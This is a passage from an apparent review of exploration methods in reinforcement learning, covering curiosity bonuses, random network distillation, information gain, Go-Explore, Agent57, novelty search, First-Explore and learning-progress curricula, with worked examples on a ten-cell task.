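A curiosity bonus can also depend on a state's share of visits instead of its number of visits. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) defines the novelty of a state as −ln p, where p is roughly the fraction of all visits that went to it. While the agent in the ten cells keeps choosing Take, the second cell's share of visits shrinks and its novelty rises, to about ln(10t) after t steps. With a weight of 0.01, a one-step agent would try the second cell after about 2,200 Takes, whereas a 1/√N bonus with that weight would never get it to do so. But the wait grows exponentially as the weight falls, reaching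 about 48 million Takes at 0.005.

### When the agent cannot see its rewards

The optimistic agent in the corridor with two coins never pushed the button that would have revealed the coins' value, because pushing it carried a known penalty. Posterior sampling has the same weakness.

Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to choose where to explore without using rewards. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and makes the least-tried pair its goal. It then computes ln t / N, where N is the count for that pair. If the result is above a fixed threshold, the agent travels to the goal. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return.

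To navigate, the agent learns a separate "successor function" for each state-action pair. This function estimates how often the agent will take that action in that state if it tries to do so as often as possible, with later occasions counting less. The agent learns the function as it would learn a return, using a made-up reward of 1 when it takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. It can always observe this reward because it knows what it has just done.

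They proved that the expected share of the first t steps spent exploring is less than

(nD / t) × (ln t / b + 1),

where n is the number of state-action pairs, D is an upper limit on the average number of steps needed to reach any of them, and b is the threshold. The ten cells have 20 pairs, and an agent that walks straight to its goal needs at most ten steps. With b = 1, the limit is about 20% of the first 10,000 steps and 0.3% of the first million. If the agent wandered at random until it hit its goal, D would be 2,046 and the limit for the first million steps would be 61%. In either case the agent keeps trying everything but spends a vanishing share of its time on it, so its behaviour converges to the best policy. A steady easy reward can't outbid this kind of exploration, because the size of the reward plays no part in the decision to explore.

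The experiments used small grids with distracting coins and a version of RiverSwim. They compared the new method with an optimistic learner, UCB, a count-based intrinsic reward and plain random exploration. In some versions the agent saw every reward. In others, the environment hid non-zero rewards half the time, or deducted 0.2 from the agent's reward for seeing them. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs in every condition. The optimistic learner did as well as possible when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but hiding rewards at random half the time was enough to make it settle on worse policies.

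The method requires an agent that can count every state and action and get from any state to any other. It doesn't yet extend to camera images or continuous movement.

### Prediction error and random network distillation

For larger environments, researchers often reward an agent for being surprised. One network turns each observation s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s). A second network, f, predicts the next list from the current state and action. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of the prediction:

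r_int = ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖².

The second network then trains on what actually happened, so the same event earns less next time.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one choice of φ, the curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games, although it was not trained on the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new sights on the way to a high score. In a few games the curious agent did worse than the random one.

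They also noticed that their agents avoided dying. Death sent an agent back to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In the ten-cell row, a Take also sends the agent back to the start. Curiosity therefore makes Advance more appealing and the return to the start less so, although the agent must still give up 0.1 a step.

Burda and colleagues then added an extrinsic reward. In a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, the agent earned 1 only for reaching the room furthest from its start. Agents without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial, while those with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. This is strong evidence that curiosity helps when rewards are sparse, but the maze had no easy reward that the agents had to give up. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, a curiosity weight of 0.01 improved the score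 in four.

Random network distillation measures novelty without predicting what happens next. As Pecháč and colleagues explain it, the method uses two networks that both receive the current state. The target network, Φ_T, has random connections that never change. The predictor, Φ_P, trains to copy the target's output on the states that the agent visits. The intrinsic reward is

r_int = ‖Φ_T(s) − Φ_P(s)‖².

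The predictor copies the target well on familiar states and badly on new ones, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. Pecháč and colleagues identify two serious drawbacks. The method depends on a good initial choice of the random network, and the intrinsic reward fades as the predictor improves. The fading is a particular problem when the intrinsic reward competes with an easy reward that stays at 0.1 forever. Their version also trains the target network, which makes it harder to copy and slows the fading. Agents trained this way completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare.

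These methods can handle images, but they generally lack the convergence guarantees of optimistic methods in small environments.

### Information gain

An agent can also earn intrinsic reward for how much it learns. Suppose it has a list of possible worlds and gives each one a probability, q before an observation and p after it. The information gain is

r_int = Σ p × log₂(p/q), with the sum over all possible worlds.

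If an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely and an observation rules one out, the agent gains 1 bit of information. Seeing the same thing again gives it no more.

Information gain does not depend on the size of the reward. A full attempt at the ten-cell row becomes just worthwhile at a 1.1% chance of success. The expected information gain is then only 0.087 bits, so each bit would need a weight of about 12 to make up for the forgone Takes. At the same chance of success, the gain would be no larger if the reward at the end were 1,000.

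*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines whether an agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward also gathers the most useful evidence. In the main example, a machine has a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent permanently chooses between two modes, inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. Playing keeps the display showing random colours and digits, whose odds the agent already knows.

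Viteri and colleagues proved that agents that maximise a standard count bonus over 64 steps or more always skip the inspection. Agents that maximise the surprise of their observations also skip it, at any discount factor below 1, because the display keeps surprising them. Agents that maximise information gain choose to inspect. More generally, Viteri and colleagues proved that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent initially gives each some probability, an agent that maximises total information gain never chooses a policy when a strictly more informative one is available.

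Small changes to the formula can break this. One alternative adds up how far each probability moves. If there are 16 equally likely worlds, learning the answer all at once earns a reward of 1.875. Learning three of the four binary facts that identify the world, one at a time, earns 1 for each fact, or 3 in total. An agent with this reward would therefore choose to learn the three facts rather than the full answer.

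These results are for perfect planners with no extrinsic reward, so they don't show when information gain would outweigh a reward of 0.1 per step. Exact information gain also takes a lot of computation, since the agent has to maintain probabilities over everything that might be true.

### The noisy television

Curiosity can create an easy reward of its own. Suppose a television switches to one of 32 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even an agent that understands the television perfectly can't predict the next channel. If its intrinsic reward is the surprise −log₂ P, where P is the probability it gave to the channel it saw, the agent earns 5 bits from every press, forever. The television is always available and takes no skill to use.

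Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment into their nine-room maze by adding a television and an action that changed the channel. Agents learned drastically more slowly with both types of features tested, but some still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. In the version in Savinov and Lillicrap's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by contrast, the agent stays in front of the television forever.

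The distraction doesn't have to be truly random. Savinov and Lillicrap describe agents in a maze that spent their time marking the walls with a laser-like gadget. The simulation's physics determined the marks, but the agents' models weren't good enough to predict them.

Their remedy was to reward the agent for observations unlike any in its memory of the current attempt. Once it has seen all the channels, switching between them earns little reward. This works for a limited set of programmes but may fail if the screen shows fresh noise. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found that a later bonus based on similarity to past observations still favoured random events in a test with images of handwritten digits.

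Other methods try to separate what the agent could learn from what is unpredictable. One trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ, because models with enough data should predict the same odds even for a random event. Another estimates how noisy each event is and subtracts that from the prediction error. A third rewards learning progress, measured as the recent drop in prediction error, because noise gives no lasting progress. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes learning progress as a later refinement of surprise-based curiosity.

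Hou and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its sensor readings with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible positions and speeds that the car visited, averaged over five runs.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in features that the agent can influence | 91% | 13% |
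| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Disagreement between models | 91% | 61% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |

The collapse in the first row is large. Predicting only what the agent can influence was supposed to filter out noise, but here the agent could switch the noise on. The advantage of learning progress over disagreement is less certain, because it is smaller than the spread between runs and Hou and colleagues were testing their own method.

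A bonus that fades once there is nothing left to learn will get the agent away from a television, but it does not solve the easy-reward problem, because an extrinsic reward of 0.1 remains after the bonus has gone.

### Which bonus works best?

Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents that sought six kinds of intrinsic reward in mazes of 100 states. Some mazes had a room where actions had random results, and some had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave. Agents that sought surprise spent much of their time in the random room. In mazes with a sink, agents that sought novelty discovered the rest of the maze fastest. Agents that sought surprise or information gain tended to try every action, and many of those actions led back to the sink.

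Across 135 types of maze, information gain was generally best for discovering states and for building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. A mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures. It also did well when the researchers hid an extrinsic reward in the maze and timed how long the agent took to reach it. But the agents had perfect memories and planned with a learned model, and no easy reward competed with the hidden one. The study is therefore better evidence about how an agent should search than about how to get it to start searching.

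The work of Malegaonkar and colleagues is closer to that second question. In their invisible-path task, a small penalty for each step off the path had cut agents' success rate to 0%, and two exploration bonuses got them exploring again. The agents fell off the path more often and, as a result, began to complete it. In the second task, where agents had to remember an object, a bonus helped the networks stuck at chance but barely helped the two already above it. The path result suggests that a bonus can outweigh a real extrinsic incentive, although that incentive was a penalty rather than a reward.

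### Does the bonus change what the agent ends up doing?

A common objection to exploration bonuses is that an agent trained on the task reward plus a bonus will learn to maximise the sum, which may not be what the task requires. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite an example that earlier researchers called "dancing with skulls", in which those researchers' agents stood next to deadly hazards because being there was rare and so earned a bonus.

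Reward shaping can avoid the problem if the extra reward has the right form. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole lifetime these additions cancel, apart from the potential of the starting state. The discounted total of the extra rewards is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies can't change.

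Suppose each of the ten cells has a potential equal to its number. At γ = 0.99, an Advance from the fifth cell earns an extra 0.94, and a Take from there loses 4.01. Advance now has the higher immediate reward in each of the first nine cells. But the return from always taking falls from 10 to 9, and the return from always advancing falls from 95.5 to 94.5, so the difference is unchanged. For the same reason, shaping can't make the hard reward worth pursuing for an agent that is right to decline it.

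A curiosity bonus doesn't fit this form directly, because it depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) converts any intrinsic reward into one that leaves the best policy unchanged.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tested whether this guarantee matters in practice. They used five grid puzzles where the agent had to reach a goal, sometimes by finding a key or opening doors in the right order. They compared agents without a bonus to agents with a count bonus, a bonus for varied actions, or a prediction-error bonus, and tested each bonus with and without GRM. They ran each combination ten times. Agents could learn most of the puzzles without a bonus, which gave the researchers normal behaviour to compare against.

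On four of the maps, they measured how differently the trained agents moved around the grid, from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for no overlap. Agents with ordinary bonuses differed from agents without a bonus by 0.59 on average, and agents whose bonuses used GRM differed by 0.60. GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agents without a bonus in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns the best possible policy, because many of these agents had not reached that policy in their limited training. Two agents trained the same way would also differ somewhat by chance.

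When a bonus changed an agent's final behaviour, the result was not always worse. On some maps, agents with a bonus took more direct routes than agents without one. But on a map of four connected rooms, most bonuses lowered the average reward, apparently because the agents kept exploring instead of looking for the goal. On the hardest map, only agents with a count bonus learned the task. They succeeded in four of ten runs with the ordinary bonus and in six of ten with GRM.

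## Can an agent explore without giving up what it has?

When a single policy both explores and collects reward, an exploration bonus has to compete with the easy reward at every step. Several research groups have avoided this by having the agent explore under one rule or policy while a second policy or a stored record preserves its ability to collect reward. Parisi and colleagues did this in small grids where the agent could count every action. Other groups have done it in video games and with simulated robots.

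### Return first, then explore

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways in which curious agents lose promising places, one of which it calls detachment. For example, an agent starts between two mazes, and curiosity leads it halfway through the western one. By chance it then wanders into the eastern maze and explores all of that. Nothing then draws it back to the unexplored half of the western maze, because the route there is already familiar and earns almost no bonus, and the agent's network has probably forgotten it.

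The other problem, derailment, occurs when an agent does head back to a place it has already reached. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do, including the trip back to where further exploration should start. In the ten-cell row, an agent that advances but acts at random 10% of the time reaches the tenth cell from the first in 63% of attempts. On a known route of 100 steps, it would arrive in about 0.6%.

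Go-Explore keeps an archive of places the agent has reached and how it reached them. The archive starts with only the initial state, and the program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for places that the agent has rarely visited or that recently led somewhere new.
2. Return there without any random actions.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 mostly random moves.
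4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known place if the agent has found a shorter or higher-scoring one.

Screen images rarely repeat exactly, so the program shrinks each one to a tiny greyscale picture and treats all images that shrink to the same picture as one place.

In the ten-cell row, suppose that on each try the program picks a known cell at random, puts the agent there and lets it take one random action. With k cells in the archive, the program needs 2k tries on average to get one cell further. Finding the reward of 10 therefore takes an average of 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 tries, compared with 2,046 steps for a uniformly random agent. The value of Take doesn't affect this total, because the search never compares Take with Advance.

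Go-Explore's rule of favoring higher-scoring routes might still cause trouble when an easy reward never runs out. A route that begins with a thousand Takes scores higher than a direct one, so the stored routes could keep getting longer. A designer could avoid this by preferring short routes over high-scoring ones.

### What Go-Explore achieved

The main version of Go-Explore returns to a place by reloading the simulator's exact saved state instead of retracing its steps. This produces a list of actions that worked once but may fail if anything changes, so a second phase trains a network to reproduce the best routes despite random disturbances.

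*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested this version on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or on which earlier methods had scored below humans. During the tests the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, so a memorised list of moves would not work. Go-Explore beat the average human score in all eleven games and the best earlier method in ten. It tied with the best earlier method in Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. The table gives some of the preprint's scores.

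| Game | Best earlier method | Average human | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 69,571 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −10,386 | −4,336 | −3,660 |
| Freeway | 34 | 30 | 34 |

Pitfall is the most relevant of these games to the easy-reward problem. It has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many actions carry a small penalty. Earlier agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, which gave them a safe score of zero, higher than their first attempts at exploring had earned.

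In another test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only for succeeding. Neither a standard policy-gradient method nor an agent with a count-based bonus found any reward in a billion frames, even though the count-based agent grouped states into places the same way Go-Explore did. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves with about a fiftieth of the data, and the trained policies then succeeded in 99% of trials.

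Resets may account for much of this advantage. Returning before exploring also works without them, but much less efficiently. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that travels back to each place using a learned policy. With hand-made descriptions of the agent's position, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, far above human averages. The version with resets and similar descriptions averaged about 1.7 million and 103,000. The scores without resets were still rising when training stopped, so the true gap may be smaller.

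### One policy explores and another collects

An agent can also learn several policies at once that explore to different degrees. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained a family of policies in one network. Each policy is trained with its own weight β on the intrinsic reward, from zero for a policy that learns only from the task's reward to a maximum for the most exploratory one.

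Their intrinsic reward doesn't fade to nothing over training. Most of it comes from a memory that the agent empties at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), so a place it has visited many times can be novel again in the next attempt. This keeps the bonus from shrinking while the easy reward stays fixed. But a single policy trained with this bonus would keep pursuing novelty at the expense of the task's own reward, so the family needs a member with β = 0. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall, where earlier methods had needed human demonstrations or hand-made features to score at all.

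Never Give Up gave every policy an equal share of the practice. Its successor, *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), has a controller that chooses one of 32 policies at the start of each episode, using a version of the upper confidence bound rule based only on recent episodes. The policies differ in how much weight they give intrinsic reward and in their discount factors, which range from 0.99 to 0.9999, so the controller adjusts both how much the agent explores and how much it values later rewards. In some games, the controller at first chose policies with more weight on intrinsic reward and lower discount factors, then moved to policies with less weight on intrinsic reward and higher discount factors.

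Agent57 was the first learner of its kind to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Never Give Up had beaten the benchmark on 51. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the tests used mostly deterministic games, which are easier than those in their own evaluation.

A small experiment with Agent57's design shows that collecting and exploring can interfere with each other when one network handles both. The agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room, and touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best collecting policy walks straight to the coin, while the best exploring policy avoids it and visits everywhere else. When a single network estimated the combined value of the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, the collecting policy did worse as the weight on curiosity grew. With a separate network for each reward, that weight affected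 the collecting policy much less.

For the separation to be useful, a collecting policy must be able to learn from experience that it would not have produced itself. Sarsa is poorly suited to this because it learns the value of whatever the agent actually does next. Q-learning instead updates towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state. It therefore learns the value of acting well from then on, even if the agent that gathered the data acted badly. With enough data from a uniformly random agent in the ten cells, Q-learning at γ = 0.99 would prefer Advance everywhere, even in the first three cells, where Take is better for the random agent itself.

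Agent57 made only partial use of this. It used each piece of experience to train just the policy that had gathered it, so the other policies benefited only through the shared network (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster*). The paper's own agent, MEME, trains every policy on all the data, with extra weight on the policy that gathered it. MEME passed the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. MEME also uses a different network and changes several other parts of the training, so sharing the data explains only some of the 200-fold reduction in frames.

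### Who decides when to explore?

An agent with separate policies can still follow only one at a time, and the rule that chooses between them can bring back the original problem. Agent57's controllers learn from extrinsic score. Until an exploring policy has completed the ten-cell row, it scores below a policy that always takes the easy reward, so a controller would favour the policy that takes. Agent57 is protected because its controllers pick a policy at random half the time while gathering data, which gives each of the 32 policies at least one episode in 64 on average.

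*β-DQN* (2025) continues this line of work with a different rule for choosing policies. Its controller gives priority to any policy it has not used recently. Otherwise, it prefers policies that have earned high returns and have often departed from the action that looks best. The controller can therefore choose an exploring policy before that policy has found anything valuable.

Peterson and Verstynen (2019), in *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, proposed a simpler rule and proved that it works under certain conditions. The agent has one policy for gathering information and another for collecting reward, and it follows whichever currently offers more. To be chosen, the information policy must offer more by a small margin, which they call a boredom threshold. But the proof requires that reward is never certain. Without this condition, they write, the agent would always follow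 the reward policy and never explore. The proof therefore doesn't cover an easy reward that the agent can collect at any time. They suggest that rewards could lose value with repetition, which would change the easy reward itself.

### Selecting for new behaviour

Novelty search goes further and ignores the score during the search. It describes each policy's behaviour with a list of numbers, such as a robot's final position, and keeps an archive of past descriptions. A policy's novelty is the average distance from its description to its nearest neighbours in the archive. In the ten-cell example, the description could be the furthest cell reached. If the archive contains 1, 1 and 2, and the program averages over the two nearest neighbours, a policy that reaches the fourth cell has a novelty of 2.5. A policy that always takes has a novelty of 0, however much reward it collects.

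*Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) combined this idea with evolution strategies. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a neural network, runs each one for a whole episode, and moves the network towards the copies that did best. Conti and colleagues compared ranking the copies by score, by novelty, and by an equal mixture of the two. They also tried an adaptive version, which starts with score alone and gives novelty more weight whenever progress stalls.

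In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots fish and has a limited supply of air. The networks selected for score learned to dive to the bottom, shoot fish and never come up for air. Surfacing gives up some reward now but lets the submarine earn much more later. Each figure in the table is a median over five runs.

| What the program selected for | Score in Seaquest |
|---|---|
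| Score | 960 |
| Novelty | 1,044.5 |
| Equal mixture | 2,329.7 |
| Score, then more novelty when stuck | 960 |

The networks selected for novelty learned to surface in all five runs, but they were not much better at the rest of the game. Those selected for an equal mixture of novelty and reward learned to surface and also got better at the rest of the game. The adaptive version failed because it adjusted the weight on novelty too slowly. The weight could change by only 0.05 every 50 generations, so novelty could make up at most about 20% of the total after 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every ten generations, the adaptive version matched the equal mixture.

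This is one of the clearest examples of agents leaving a real source of reward because they were pushed towards novelty. But not every learner gets stuck in Seaquest. An ordinary Q-learning agent without a novelty bonus scored 4,163, higher than all four versions, and Conti and colleagues note that another team's evolution strategy, with different settings, did not get stuck. The fish are also an imperfect easy reward, since the submarine eventually runs out of air.

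In a more controlled test, Conti and colleagues rewarded a simulated walking robot for distance travelled forwards and put a three-sided enclosure in its path. Selection for reward led the robot into the enclosure in all ten runs, and it never got out. The adaptive version also walked in, but then put more weight on novelty, escaped and earned the most reward of the four versions.

Selecting for novelty can lower the score when there is no local optimum to escape. In the game Alien, selection for score alone reached 3,284, an equal mixture of score and novelty reached 2,186, and novelty alone reached 1,125. The results also depend on how the designer describes behaviour. For the Atari games, Conti and colleagues used the console's entire memory at every step, which contains far more information than the agent gets from the screen. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*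 (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) later measured distance between whole distributions of behaviour, but a designer still has to choose what the description includes.

### Learning how to explore

In the methods described so far, a designer writes the rule for exploring, but an agent could instead learn when exploring is useful. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many environments until it can adapt to a new one using its memory of what happens there, without further changes to its network. Designers often train it to maximise total reward over a series of attempts. If exploring early makes later attempts better, the agent ought to learn to explore.

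*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) showed that an agent may never explore if doing so means giving up a reward it already has. In the paper's simplest test, the agent chooses between several levers 100 times. One lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The others give zero on average across environments, but the best one in a given environment is typically worth much more than 0.5. The best strategy is to try the unknown levers and then keep pulling the best one.

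Norman and Clune trained RL², a standard method, on this task five times. Four of the runs learned to pull only the guaranteed lever, for a total of exactly 50. When they changed the guaranteed reward to zero, RL² learned to explore and earned a high total, even though every environment now offered less reward. This is unusually direct evidence that a steady easy reward can prevent an agent from learning to explore.

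Exploring is worthwhile only for an agent that can use what it finds. Norman and Clune's method earned 127.7 on this task. Suppose another agent explores equally well but afterwards returns to the best lever with probability q, and otherwise pulls levers worth zero on average. It earns roughly 127.7q, so it beats the guaranteed 50 only if q is above about 0.39. An untrained agent's q is far lower, so training teaches it to stop exploring, and it never gets the experience it would need to learn to return to a good lever. An agent in the ten cells has the same problem when it advances less than 68% of the time.

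Their method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy uses what happened during exploration to try to get the highest return in a single episode. The explore policy gets no credit for its own reward, and training reinforces its episodes only if the exploit policy then does better than it had before. The lost 0.5 therefore no longer counts against exploring, though a poor exploit policy can weaken the training signal. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploring episodes on new environments and keep the number that gives the highest total reward.

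In a second test, the agent searches dark rooms for hidden rewards that range evenly from −4 to 2. An unknown reward averages −1. A third of the rewards are positive, with an average value of 1, so exploring a location adds an average of about 1/3 to every later attempt in which the agent makes good use of what it found. Exploring a location therefore raises the total reward only if more than three such attempts follow. First-Explore earned 2.0 over ten episodes, while two standard methods earned 0.2 each and rarely moved. A third method, HyperX, earned −0.2. Its novelty bonus, which shrinks to zero during training, made it move around more, but it never learned to use what it found.

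First-Explore also did best in mazes that the agent perceives through distance sensors. It earned 0.47, out of at most 0.64, while two of the other methods learned to spin on the spot and earned nothing. But its explore policy prepares only for the next exploit episode, so it may neglect exploration that would help later. The policy also ignores penalties, which could make it dangerous outside a simulator. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that damages the kitchen while trying out a recipe.

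### Does curiosity have to be a separate drive?

*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, an essay on gwern.net, takes the opposing view that curiosity is a skill like any other, which training will produce if, and only if, it increases reward. Curiosity increases reward only in environments with enough novelty to be worth learning about, and only for agents that live long enough to benefit, remember what they find and can act on it. An agent that meets these conditions would explore exactly as much as is useful, while one that also valued information for its own sake would sometimes explore too much.

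The essay also questions whether the conditions that make animals curious apply to machines. A kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch, while a robot can start with a copy of a trained network. Many robots can pool their experience, and each can commit to a different guess about the world without being curious. Even simple random exploration may be enough for a large population. In the ten-cell row, a million copies that take the easy reward but act at random 10% of the time would need about 11 million steps each before one of them found the reward of 10. This doesn't work for much longer tasks, since in a row of 50 cells the copies would need about 10⁶⁵ steps in total.

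The lever experiment supports part of this argument. When exploring didn't require giving up reward, RL² learned to explore from total reward alone, with no curiosity bonus. First-Explore has no such bonus either. Its explore policy learns from the reward that its exploit policy later earns. Norman and Clune suggest that, with a suitable curriculum, First-Explore could develop something like curiosity on its own.

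The same experiment shows where the argument is weakest. Exploring would have more than doubled RL²'s total reward, but training on total reward still led the agent away from exploring. The behavior of an ideally trained agent is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce when an easy reward is available. A separate drive to explore may not be necessary, but a separate training signal for exploration made a large difference here. The essay offers no experiment on this point. Some of its alternatives, such as learning from recordings of people, would also fall outside self-development because the agent would not have chosen the experience.

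### What exploration still costs

With a simulator, an agent can explore without giving anything up, because one copy can keep collecting the easy reward while others search, and reloading a saved state undoes any mistake. Few physical environments allow this. Never Give Up doesn't need to reload states, but its intrinsic reward relies on a memory that empties between episodes. Without episodes, the memory would never empty, and the agent would keep getting little intrinsic reward for returning to places it had already visited.

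These methods also need a lot of memory and experience. Go-Explore stores a route to every place in its archive, and First-Explore needs a network that can take in all its earlier episodes at once. Agent57 used 78 billion frames per game, which is about 41 years of continuous play at normal Atari speed. MEME used 390 million, or about 75 days.

An agent that can't reset also loses reward while it explores. Suppose the agent in the ten cells has to walk to whichever cell it wants to explore from, using Take to get back to the start. If it picks among known cells at random, it needs about 494 steps on average to find the reward of 10. Searching this way and then always advancing has an expected return of about 5 at γ = 0.99, half of what the agent would get from always taking. If it always explores from the furthest cell it knows, the search takes about 65 steps and the expected return is about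 58.

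## How can an agent set itself harder tasks without a teacher?

An agent that explores separately from collecting reward still has to decide what to practise. The ten-cell row offers few choices, but a robot or a language model could attempt thousands of tasks, many of which it has already mastered and many more of which are impossible. A teacher can put tasks in order for a student, but an agent can also choose for itself, for instance by tracking which tasks it is getting better at.

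### What makes a curriculum external?

Any curriculum needs a set of possible tasks, a way to check success, and a way to choose the next task. The curriculum is external if something outside the learner makes that choice.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposes training a learner in a simulated, text-based world. A scripted program, the Teacher, would assign tasks and give a reward of 1 when the learner's behaviour exactly matched one of a few stored answers. The learner would begin by repeating single characters, then learn commands for moving and turning, and later carry out instructions such as finding an apple. Each level would build on skills from earlier levels, but the learner could find its own order for the tasks within a level.

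Mikolov and colleagues also plan for easy rewards. They want the learner to discover that taking a short-term reward can mean losing more reward later, as when it hoards poor food instead of looking further away for better food. The plan includes "time off", when the learner has no assigned task, and they expect it to learn to be curious then because curiosity leads to more reward later. Norman and Clune's lever experiment gives reason to doubt this, because training on total reward taught most of their agents not to explore when a guaranteed reward was available. Time off might still help, because a learner without a task has less reward to give up.

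In automatic environment design, a separate program builds new mazes or obstacle courses and keeps those that suit the learner's current ability. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the forerunners of its own method. The curriculum is still external because the program orders the tasks, rather than a person or the learner. It differs only slightly from a curriculum the learner sets itself, though, because the learner's own results determine which environments the program keeps.

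| Approach | What picks the next task | What the designer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher | The teacher, with some choice for the learner within a level | The tasks, their levels, the accepted answers and the rewards |
| Automatic environment design | A separate program | The range of environments, the reward in them and the rule for judging them |
| Goals chosen from a list | The learner | The list and a success check for each goal |
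| Tasks written by the learner | The learner | A language for writing tasks and a program that checks the answers |

Only the last two rows meet the second part of the definition of self-development, and even there the designer decides what counts as success.

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives two reasons for letting the learner choose the order of its tasks. A robot that learns throughout its life might need thousands of tasks, and someone would have to design easier versions and a reward for each one. Designers are also bad at guessing which tasks will be easy for a robot.

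### Learning progress, step by step

Learning progress is the recent rate of change of an agent's competence or prediction accuracy on an activity. Ideally the agent would choose whatever it is about to get better at, but it can't observe future improvement. Most methods therefore use past improvement as a stand-in. In the simplest version, the agent does the following:

1. It records its successes and failures on each activity.
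2. It works out its success rate over a recent set of attempts and over an earlier set.
3. It subtracts the earlier rate from the recent one.
4. It usually practises the activity with the largest difference, but sometimes picks one at random.

Suppose an agent has three activities.

| Activity | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
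| B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks B. If it chooses at random 20% of the time, it spends about 87% of its practice on B and under 7% each on A and C. It now rarely practices A, although it succeeds at A most often.

Later, B levels off, rising only from 0.90 to 0.92. By then, a few of the random attempts at C have succeeded, and its rate has gone from 0 to 0.05. C now shows the most progress, so the agent switches to it. Until those first successes, the agent could not distinguish C from an impossible task.

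Many researchers use the absolute value of the difference, so that an agent also returns to a skill it is losing. If A fell from 0.95 to 0.80, it would score 0.15, as B did at first.

An agent can always collect the 0.1 reward from Take, so its success rate stays at 1 and its learning progress is zero. Learning progress therefore gives the agent no additional reason to keep choosing Take.

However, the easy reward of 0.1 is still available. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest adding learning progress to extrinsic reward in a weighted sum, but this has the same weakness as other bonuses that fade. It seems safer to count only the agent's chosen goal during practice periods and to count extrinsic reward at other times.

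### The robot on the playmat

Measuring progress is harder than the three activities suggest, because a robot doesn't start with a list of activities. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes how a robot can go wrong if it only compares its latest prediction errors with those from a moment ago. In front of a television that shows only static, the robot could open and close its eyes. Its errors would drop sharply each time it closed them, because darkness is perfectly predictable and static isn't, so it would register progress without learning anything.

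Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares errors only between similar situations. All the robot's experiences start in one region. Once a region contains too many experiences, the program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each part are as alike as possible. For each region, the program averages roughly the last 25 prediction errors and subtracts the result from the same average taken 15 predictions earlier. The robot usually chooses the action whose region shows the largest drop in average error.

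Oudeyer and colleagues first tested this on a simulated robot with two wheels and a toy that reacted to sounds. Some sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance between them was easy to predict. Others stopped the toy, and the distance then depended on the robot's wheel speeds. The remaining sounds made the toy move at random. The robot concentrated first on the easy sounds, then on those that stopped the toy, and mostly avoided the rest.

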